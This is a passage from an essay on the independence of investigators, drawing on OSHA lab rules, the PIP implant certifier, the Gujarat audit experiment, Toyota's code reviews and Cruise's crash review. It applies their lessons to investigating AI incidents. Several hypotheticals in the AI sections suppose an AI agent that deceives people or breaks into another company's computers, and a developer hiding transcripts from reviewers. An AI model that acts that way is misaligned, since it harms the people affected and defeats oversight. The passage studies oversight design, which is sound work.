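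OSHA replaced its policy in 2019. A 2016 draft of the new directive, OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*, moved closer to the international standards. Under the draft, a laboratory identifies the risks to its own impartiality and controls them well enough that a reasonable person would still trust it. This is more flexible than a 2 per cent threshold, but the laboratory is the first to judge its own impartiality.

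The draft also made it harder for a manufacturer to shop around for a favourable laboratory. If a client moved a product from one recognised laboratory to another, the new laboratory had to obtain the old one's full report, its factory inspection reports from the past 12 months and evidence that the manufacturer had dealt with any problems those reports identified. AI developers face no such rule. A developer that disliked one reviewer's findings could hire a second who didn't know about the first review, much as the client in NSPE's Case 85-4 could have done. Requiring the second reviewer to obtain and cite any earlier review would remove most of the benefit of replacing the first.

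The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) lets some manufacturers of children's products use laboratories that they own, although it normally requires testing by a laboratory that the manufacturer does not own, manage or control. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* describes this exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which must hold the same ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation as any other. The Commission must also find that using the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory needs procedures that shield its results from undue influence, alert the Commission immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and let staff report such attempts to the Commission in confidence. The manufacturer must adopt a written policy against undue influence and have the relevant staff sign a statement that they have been trained on the subject.

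A developer's own incident team could work under similar conditions. Its members see the full archive, and they would probably be the first to know if a manager asked them to leave out a transcript. The arrangement depends on an agency that can receive their complaints about such requests and stop accepting the team's reports.

### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. European law required a certifier, known as a notified body, to approve the company's design and quality system before the implants could carry the CE safety mark. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

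TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents and audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures and records for controlling production. The Court of Justice of the European Union later described this work in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier visited the factory eight times and announced each visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

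Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent.

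PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. The case does not prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because a salaried government inspector who announced every visit and tested nothing could have missed the industrial silicone too. But a manufacturer choosing between certifiers has little reason to pay extra for one that will distrust it. The European Union has since required notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of devices, though manufacturers still choose and pay them. In the United States, a 2019 OSHA directive similarly requires recognised laboratories to check factories without warning the manufacturer, according to FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020).

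An outsider who reads a developer's safety procedures and interviews its staff, but never sees the agent's transcripts, is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland, which did not examine the gel. Bills for computing time could serve the same purpose as the silicone invoices. If a developer paid for 10,000 runs but handed over records of only 6,000, the investigator would know to ask about the rest.

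### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much difference it makes when the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. Cases like PIP can't show this, because nobody knows what a differently appointed inspector would have found. Working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, the researchers changed how auditors were appointed and paid at half of a group of factories and kept the old system at the rest.

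Under the old system, which the state's High Court had introduced in 1996, each highly polluting plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules required audit teams to have qualifications and renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

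The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules, chosen at random, and kept 240 on the old system for comparison. They made four changes:

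- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where.
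- In the second year they paid auditors according to their accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they varied. If an auditor reported 80 units of a pollutant, the repeat reading was 100 and the standard deviation was 40, the score was −0.5. They averaged the scores for six water pollutants, did the same for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. An overall score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average.

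Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges, unannounced, to some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and 29 per cent of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract suspicion than very low readings.

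The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors under the new rules reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old rules, after allowing for the levels measured in repeat checks. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

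Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new rules as a package almost certainly caused these differences. Better auditors do not explain them. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants under both systems, and the effect on reporting held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under each. The same firms reported more honestly when someone other than the plant had appointed them, paid them and might check their readings, which suggests that an auditor's honesty is not mainly a matter of character.

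The design cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, a fixed fee from the central fund and a chance of a repeat check. The new system is unlikely to have worked mainly by raising auditors' profits, and so giving them more to lose if the regulator disqualified them. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Pay for accuracy began a year later than the other changes, and they found some evidence that it improved reporting further, though this evidence is weaker because it does not come from random assignment.

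They argued that the changes depended on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Repeat checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

The study has limits. About 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, though the rates were similar in both groups. Auditors volunteered for the new system, which lasted only two years. Money raised for the study financed the central fund, so the experiment did not test whether a government could persuade or compel industry to pay for such a scheme permanently.

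### Applying the changes to AI

Random assignment works only if there are enough competent investigators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and all of them measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Far fewer organisations can investigate why an AI agent broke into another company's computers. Suppose three are qualified, but one works inside the developer as an embedded assessor and another has a large contract with it. Only the third could be assigned, so the choice would not be random. Licensed AI verifiers, which some legislators have proposed, could enlarge the pool. Until then, letting someone other than the developer appoint the investigator would provide part of the benefit of random assignment, because the developer could neither choose a lenient investigator nor dismiss a strict one.

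A central fund can work with a small pool of investigators. Developers could pay into it each year, and a body they did not control could use the money to pay investigators at a rate set before the work began. The Gujarat plants had no choice about their auditors because the regulator notified them of the new rules by letter. A voluntary fund would be weaker, since a developer could leave after a harsh report.

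Repeat checks should work better for AI than for pollution in one respect, because two teams can examine identical evidence. The colleges usually measured a plant's emissions days after the auditor had, and the emissions could have changed by then, but a preserved transcript stays the same. Suppose the first team reads 1,000 transcripts and classifies 40 as deceptive. A second team could classify 200 of the transcripts, chosen at random, without seeing the first team's labels. If the first team had marked 8 of those 200 as deceptive and the second marked 20, readers would know that the original figure depended heavily on judgment or was too low.

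In Gujarat, the researchers could treat the college's reading as the truth because both sides used the same technology to measure the same chemical. No instrument measures whether an AI agent intended to deceive someone, so if two teams of investigators disagreed about that, nobody would know which was right. Paying investigators for accuracy would therefore mean paying them for agreeing with the second team, and the first team might lose money for noticing something subtle that the second had missed. Such payments would suit only countable facts, such as how many files the agent copied. A second team is still worth having for questions of judgment, because an investigator subject to the allegiance effect would then have reason to expect scrutiny from people the developer did not hire.

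The second team also needs its own access to the archive. If the developer left out the worst 50 transcripts and gave both teams the same 1,000, the teams could agree and both be wrong.

Serious AI incidents are rarer than factory audits, so checking one investigation in five would not be enough. With five investigations in a year and a 20 per cent chance of checking each, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that nobody checked any of them. Checking every major investigation would cost more per case, but there would be few cases.

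Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. Its files for the plants in the study linked 8,627 inspections to 4,269 warnings and penalties, which ranged from letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. An AI developer that expects no penalty for what an investigator finds has less reason to change its systems, even if the report is accurate.

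## Toyota and the source code behind unintended acceleration

Between 2009 and 2013, three teams of engineers examined whether the electronics in Toyota's cars could make them accelerate without the driver intending it. Toyota hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy that the robotaxi company Cruise later hired after one of its crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), brought in engineers from NASA. People suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which runs inside machines. All three teams needed the source code, the form of the software that people can read and edit, which Toyota held.

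In older cars a mechanical linkage joins the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls the engine's power by limiting its air. Toyota began replacing the linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves the valve. In principle, a fault in the computer could open the throttle without anyone touching the pedal.

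Reports of unintended acceleration were rare. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) counted 9,698 among the 426,911 complaints NHTSA received about all makes of car from 2000 to 2010. Toyotas accounted for 3,054 of them. Complaints rose after news coverage, and some had simple causes, such as floor mats that trapped the pedal. But more than half described a wide throttle opening that nobody could explain.

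### Exponent's study for Toyota

Toyota retained Exponent in December 2009 and promised to have the results peer reviewed and published. Exponent wrote an interim report by 4 February 2010. According to Evertiq's *Toyota*, Exponent's engineers could not make any test car accelerate unprompted. Each car either behaved normally or entered a fail-safe mode that sharply reduced the engine's power or shut it off. In a draft status paper that May, Exponent (2010) listed a wider programme that included reading the source code, searching it automatically for errors and testing the software on simulators.

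Toyota later published the full study, which reported that Exponent had found no defect in the electronics or software that could cause unintended acceleration. Exponent also concluded that the fail-safes would prevent any such event. This second claim is much stronger, because it covers even faults that Exponent had not found.

Toyota called the study independent, but it had chosen the firm, was paying for the work and was facing lawsuits in which the findings would matter. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it meant that outsiders needed a way to check them, and they could not read the code.

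### NASA's four months with the code

NHTSA asked NASA for help in March 2010 and agreed to reimburse its costs, fully at first and partly under a second agreement that August. The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* says the team read the code in a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and later also in the San Jose offices of a law firm working for Toyota. NASA agreed not to take code or design documents away, and it encrypted its own tools and interim results because it was using computers supplied by Toyota.

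Toyota cooperated closely with NASA. Its engineers met the team four times a day, flew in specialists from Japan and answered more than 100 formal requests. Each evening they phoned Japan so that colleagues there could work on the questions overnight. This helped NASA quickly learn a large, unfamiliar program with comments in Japanese, but it also meant that much of what NASA knew about the system came from Toyota.

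The team concentrated on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry because it had a consistently high rate of complaints. The team searched the code with tools that neither Toyota nor Exponent had used, since different tools catch different errors. It also built models of the throttle software and explored their possible behaviour exhaustively. Other NASA engineers examined six cars that NHTSA had obtained from people who had complained. They exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, which made some engines slow or stall but none speed up.

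One complainant's accelerator pedal contained a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, that had partly short-circuited its two position sensors. NASA worked out that a specific second fault could then make the computer register the pedal as pressed. An engineer named Gilbert had already produced a similar effect by wiring faults into a car. But faults like these should usually have left error codes, and NASA found no sign of them in the warranty records.

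NASA's other hypothetical cause was a software failure that opened the throttle, left fuel and ignition working normally and went undetected by the system that monitored the main processor. The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for such a failure to occur. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings described in the complaints, but wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system".

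US Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood dropped that qualification when he announced the results. "The verdict is in," he said in a Department of Transportation statement, adding that there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

NASA had also listed unfinished work. It had traced only one of the three places where Toyota's software used indirect recursion, in which functions call one another in a loop, and had left the other two unanalysed. Programmers normally avoid this pattern in safety-critical software. Each call takes up space in a small area of memory called the stack, and if the stack overflows, it can corrupt other data. Toyota's analysis tool predicted that the stack would need at most 1,688 bytes, but the tool could not account for recursion. Toyota allowed 4,096 bytes to be safe and said its engineers had checked by hand that the loops ended.

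### The order that opened the code

Barr gained access through litigation. In March 2011 James Selna, a federal judge in California, signed an order on how lawyers and experts in a large group of combined lawsuits could review Toyota's code. The two sides had agreed its terms after three hearings. *Case Protective Order* (2018) reproduces the order with long passages blacked out, but the main conditions are readable:

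- Reviewers worked in a secure room, where a neutral administrator maintained the computers. They could not make their own copies of the code except for limited purposes such as analysis, and they took notes in bound notebooks with numbered pages.
- Toyota learned each new reviewer's name ten days in advance and could object. It could also object to any analysis tool that reviewers wanted to add. The judge would settle disputes that the two sides could not.
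- Toyota could not see the reviewers' working papers, but it had up to ten business days to raise concerns about a final expert report before the report left the building.
- Reviewers could use the code, and what they learned from it, only in that litigation.

This arrangement gave Toyota less control over the computers than NASA's had, and it let a judge overrule the company's objections. Toyota still kept custody of the code. A similar room would let opposing experts read an AI developer's transcripts without taking users' private messages out of it.

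The order covered the federal cases, but the best-known trial, *Bookout v. Toyota*, was held in an Oklahoma state court. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) describes similar conditions for Barr. The room was the size of a hotel room and held five cubicles, and guards let nobody wear a belt or watch or carry paper in or out. The consultancy was a persistent critic of Toyota and had published Kane, Liberman and colleagues' *Update Report* (2010) on unintended acceleration.

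In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr recounts that lawyers for many of the people suing Toyota hired him about half a year after he blogged about NASA's report. So they could have read some of his views before choosing him. He led seven engineers from January 2012, reviewed the code for more than 20 months and wrote an 800-page report.

Courts have opened other carmakers' code to review too. In *Johnson et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to let Ford withhold its throttle code entirely and told both sides to negotiate terms for a protected review.

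### How a software task can die

An engine computer does many jobs by switching rapidly between small programs called tasks. One might read a sensor every few thousandths of a second while another updates the cruise control. The operating system does the switching and keeps a record in memory, stored as bits (0s and 1s), of which tasks to run. If an electrical disturbance or a programming error flips the wrong bit, the operating system can stop running a task while everything else continues, a failure Barr called task death.

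He focused on one task, called Task X in court because its real name was confidential. It controlled the throttle, the cruise control and many of the main processor's fail-safes. If it died, the throttle could stay open, and fail-safes that should have reacted would stop too. In one vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the task's death left the throttle stuck and the car passed 90. No fail-safe acted during 30 seconds of acceleration. Tests also showed that if the task died while the driver was pressing the brake, the acceleration would end only if the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

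The tests show what could happen after a task died, but not how often tasks die on the road. Barr and the earlier investigators disagreed about whether other safeguards would have stopped the failure.

One such safeguard stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can detect a flipped bit and often repair it. Toyota told NASA in an email that the 2005 Camry had this protection, but Barr testified that it did not. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, pointed out that Exponent also wrote in its public report that the main processor had error correction. NASA had noted that the software protected throttle variables by keeping several copies, but Barr found critical values without a copy.

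The Camry also had a watchdog, a mechanism that restarts the computer if it stops working properly. The main processor restarts in about a tenth of a second, too quickly for a driver to notice. Toyota reasoned that endless recursion or a stack overflow would trigger a restart, and its tests had produced no restarts. NASA thought a recursion or timing failure was highly likely to cause a restart. According to Barr, the watchdog could never detect the death of a major task. If he was right, a test without a restart would not show that every task had kept running.

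A separate chip also monitored the main processor. Koopman objected that NASA's reports analysed only the main processor's software, not the monitor chip's. Safety Research & Strategies adds that Toyota had not checked the monitor chip's code, which came from its supplier Denso, even as Toyota executives ruled out the engine software as a cause. NASA described its access as unrestricted, while Barr testified that the agency had not seen all the code. These statements could both be true if Toyota showed NASA everything it had reviewed itself but not the supplier's code.

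The investigators disagreed about whether the code was well written. NASA ran an error-finding tool that produced 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 when the line count included comments and blank lines. NASA regarded a figure near or below one as a sign of a well-managed development process. Barr and Koopman called the code "spaghetti", a programmer's insult for tangled software, and Barr read the jury an internal document in which a Toyota programmer had used a similar word. Koopman criticised the code's more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of the program can read or change.

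NASA also counted 7,134 violations of 35 rules from a car-industry coding standard, while Barr counted 81,514 against the standard's 2004 edition. The two checks covered different rules and NASA had less of the code, so Barr's larger number does not show that NASA was careless. NASA and Barr could both count accurately and still form opposite opinions of Toyota's engineering, much as forensic psychologists in the allegiance experiment differed most where a test allowed for judgment.

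### The Bookout verdict

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when she lost control of the throttle. The car crashed into an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in 2013, Barr testified that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused the acceleration. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), this was the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on embedded software.

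The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could add punitive damages.

The verdict doesn't establish that Task X died in Bookout's car. Barr inferred that it had from what the software could do, because a dead task would have left no record in the car. The jurors also had other evidence, including a 150-foot skid mark from a rear tyre. Bookout's lawyer used it to argue that she had been braking, and later said the verdict rested partly on the skid marks.

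Barr's side was paying him, and its lawyers would have had little reason to call him as a witness if he had found nothing. But Toyota could challenge his work in ways that nobody outside the company could challenge Exponent's. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that Toyota questioned him under oath in July 2013 in one of the federal cases and then asked the judge to strike his report.

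### "No defect found"

When an investigator finds no defect, the product may be sound, or it may have a fault that appears only under rare conditions. If the fault is very rare, ordinary testing can barely distinguish between the two.

Toyota reported about 35 million miles of system-level testing between 2005 and 2010. NASA put the typical rate of reported unintended acceleration at one event per 1.4 billion miles. If electronics caused every one of those events and the test driving resembled normal driving, Toyota would have expected 0.025 events in its tests (35 million divided by 1.4 billion) and had about a 97.5 per cent chance of seeing none. Even if drivers reported only one event in ten, the chance of seeing none would be about 78 per cent. The clean test record was therefore very weak evidence that the electronics were safe.

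Reading code can reveal faults that road tests miss, but only in the parts investigators read and under the conditions they consider. Searching crashed cars for traces of a fault also had limits. The 2005 Camry's data recorder kept nothing from before a crash and did not record computer restarts.

The investigators also had to meet different standards of proof. NASA reserved "finding" for a conclusion it had validated in vehicle tests and supported with field evidence such as complaints, warranty records or recovered parts, so a failure that leaves no trace could hardly qualify. As the National Academies explain, NHTSA must show that a defect exists before it can establish a safety defect, so a lack of proof favours the manufacturer. In a civil trial, the plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not the cause. NASA's conclusion is therefore compatible with Barr's, but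 LaHood's was not.

### What the public could not see

NASA's published report has blank spaces where it discussed parts of the code, including the number of tasks the Camry's software ran. Lawyers and approved experts in the federal cases could read the missing passages under Judge Selna's order, but other engineers could not. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions.

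Barr's full report stayed confidential, but the trial made some of his reasoning public. Safety Research & Strategies posted drafts of his and Koopman's testimony along with Barr's slides, so other engineers could assess the proposed mechanism but couldn't check it against the code.

The limit on using the source code outside the litigation also meant that an engineer who discovered a danger to other drivers could not simply send the evidence to NHTSA, even though the NSPE code of ethics puts public safety first. A court order in an AI case could avoid this problem by naming a regulator that reviewers may warn in confidence.

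### Payment, access and time

Who paid for each investigation does not fully explain why the experts disagreed. Exponent, working for Toyota, found no defect, while Barr, working for the plaintiffs, found many. NASA did its work for the regulator, with public money, and its conclusion was closer to Exponent's than to Barr's.

Barr also had five times as long as NASA's software team. By his account he saw more of the code, and he did not rely on Toyota's statement about error correction. Since payment, time and access all differed between the two reviews, the Toyota case cannot show how much each one mattered.

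The dispute over error correction does support the narrower conclusion that an investigator with no financial reason to favour Toyota could still repeat a false statement from the company. A neutral appointment would not have corrected it. NHTSA could have asked NASA to reconsider its software findings assuming error correction was absent, at far less cost than a new investigation. To make this possible in an AI case, investigators would need to list each statement they accepted from the developer without checking, such as a claim that a safeguard was running during an incident, and identify the conclusions that depend on it.

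## Cruise and the review it commissioned of its own robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators, and Exponent, which had earlier found no defect in Toyota's electronics, to find out why the car had moved. Cruise chose these investigators itself and gave them access to its files, whereas Toyota's critics had needed a court order to read its source code. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its state regulators.

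### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, before its final stop.

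Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about which part of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after this kind of side impact it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept going. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never classified them.

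Cruise had already given the regulators much the same explanation in November, when it recalled the software in 950 cars. Exponent nevertheless wrote that it found no "software faults" that could have contributed to the crash. It apparently meant that no program had malfunctioned, since software can run as written and still produce the wrong response. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) called the same problem a software defect.

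Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. This conclusion depended more on judgment. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent allowed a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. With the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds it cited for an expected hazard, the total would have been 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, and the driver could have stopped in time. The longer reaction time is defensible, because few drivers expect a pedestrian to land in front of them from the next lane, but it also favoured the client.

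Exponent's account of what the software could have done is harder to follow. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman by braking just as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. But it also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds before she landed. Cruise blacked out much of the analysis of those seconds, so outside engineers can't easily tell whether Exponent had a good reason for reaching both conclusions.

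### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise began briefing officials that morning. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, say nothing about it, and wait for questions.

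The video kept freezing or going blank during the meeting with NHTSA, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video at 1:40 that afternoon and filed a written report about an hour later. The report had to cover events after the crash, but it left out the dragging, as did Cruise's ten-day update.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video.

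Reporters got a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise's press staff also told them that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior members of the team knew it was false.

### What the reviewers could examine

Cruise retained Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. It asked the firm to determine whether the DMV's accusation was true and what Cruise had disclosed to NHTSA, the CPUC and other officials. Quinn Emanuel also examined Cruise's dealings with the press, apparently without being asked. Smith (2024) noted this with approval in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*.

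The mandate of the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, and Exponent's work excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. Quinn Emanuel recorded the decision, but neither reviewer was responsible for judging whether it was safe.

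Within its mandate, Quinn Emanuel reported "unlimited access" to staff and records. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, because it considered this an internal review. Cruise announced both reports under the heading "Third-Party Findings".

Cruise also laid off 24 per cent of its staff on 14 December, during the review. Quinn Emanuel learned only after the layoffs of two remote operators who, according to an earlier Cruise interviewer's notes, had seen signs of the second movement. One had said that you could "see and hear the bumps". One of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm said the missing interviews were not essential, but one of its main questions was who at Cruise had known about the dragging, and when. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation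 never established exactly what the remote team saw.

The dispute with the DMV shows the effect of interviewing only one side. Of the Cruise employees at the meeting who remembered which video had played, all but one said it was the full video, and the other agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not determine which video had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence favoured the full video, without having questioned any of the officials who had watched the presentation. It added that the answer hardly mattered, because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in any case.

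Exponent also depended on Cruise. It inspected the car and studied the recordings frame by frame, but it used Cruise's data and viewing tool. It wrote that it could not guarantee the data were accurate or complete.

### Mistake or intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But it found that the evidence reviewed so far did "not establish" that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead them.

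Quinn Emanuel had good reasons to conclude that Cruise had not planned to hide the dragging from the DMV. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours, and that afternoon it played the video several times to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the car's second movement and asked about it. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been foolish to show it to agencies that might pass it on. Quinn Emanuel also reported contrary evidence, including a second-hand account of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". It reasoned that feeling relieved after the meeting did not prove that Cruise had planned to hide anything.

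The finding was easy to read as an acquittal, and SiliconANGLE headlined its report *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Smith thought the evidence about Cruise's dealings with the press was much worse than the firm's conclusion suggested, and argued that Cruise had at some point begun to mislead the public intentionally.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the government revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

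The prosecutors and Quinn Emanuel agreed on most of the facts, including that technical trouble had interrupted the video and that NHTSA received a full copy the same day. The charge concerned the written report, and Quinn Emanuel had already published much of the evidence about how Cruise prepared it. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required the deputy general counsel to approve it, and according to notes from that morning, she considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Another lawyer, who suggested edits, knew that the video shown to NHTSA had cut out before the car moved again.

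Quinn Emanuel may still have been right about some employees, despite Cruise's admission. Cruise negotiated the admission, no jury heard the evidence, and intent to "influence" an investigation may cover more than a plan to deceive. Prosecutors also had privileged documents and witnesses that the public lacked. Still, a reader who relied on the commissioned report in January would not have expected the company to admit criminal intent ten months later.

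### The other penalties

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Quinn Emanuel had more cautiously written that the staff who briefed officials "knew or should have known". The order also recorded that Cruise had rechecked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes. Quinn Emanuel's review covered only one crash, so it could not have shown whether Cruise had left details out of earlier reports.

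The CPUC made the narrower complaint that Cruise withheld information for 15 days. The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise had never offered her the video, but Quinn Emanuel found internal messages supporting the Cruise employee who said he had. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle. It then paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024).

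NHTSA's separate defect investigation casts doubt on a background fact in Quinn Emanuel's report. The firm wrote that the crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving by Cruise cars, citing only a blog post by Cruise, its client. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

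### A harsh report that still helped the client

Although Cruise commissioned the review, Quinn Emanuel criticised the chief executive and the company's lawyers, quoted embarrassing messages between executives, and rejected the excuse that the video could "speak for itself". During the review, it also made recommendations to the boards of Cruise and GM that contributed to the departure of much of Cruise's senior leadership. Outsiders can dispute its conclusion about intent largely because it published so much of the evidence.

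But the criticism harmed Cruise less than it might seem. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives. A report that blamed the old leaders for incompetence helped the new ones show regulators that the company had changed. A finding of intent would have been far more dangerous, because the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were already investigating. Cruise also faced a claim from the injured woman, which it settled for at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). None of this shows that Quinn Emanuel softened its finding, since either the allegiance effect or a fair reading of mixed evidence could have produced the same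 result.

The treatment of GM is harder to defend. GM and Cruise were both Quinn Emanuel's clients. The firm wrote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM", but also that, at GM's urging, Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in its 30-day report. Smith pointed out that the firm's report gives no names, quotations or citations for the exchanges between GM and Cruise, although it quotes Cruise's own staff at length.

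### How privilege shapes a law firm's review

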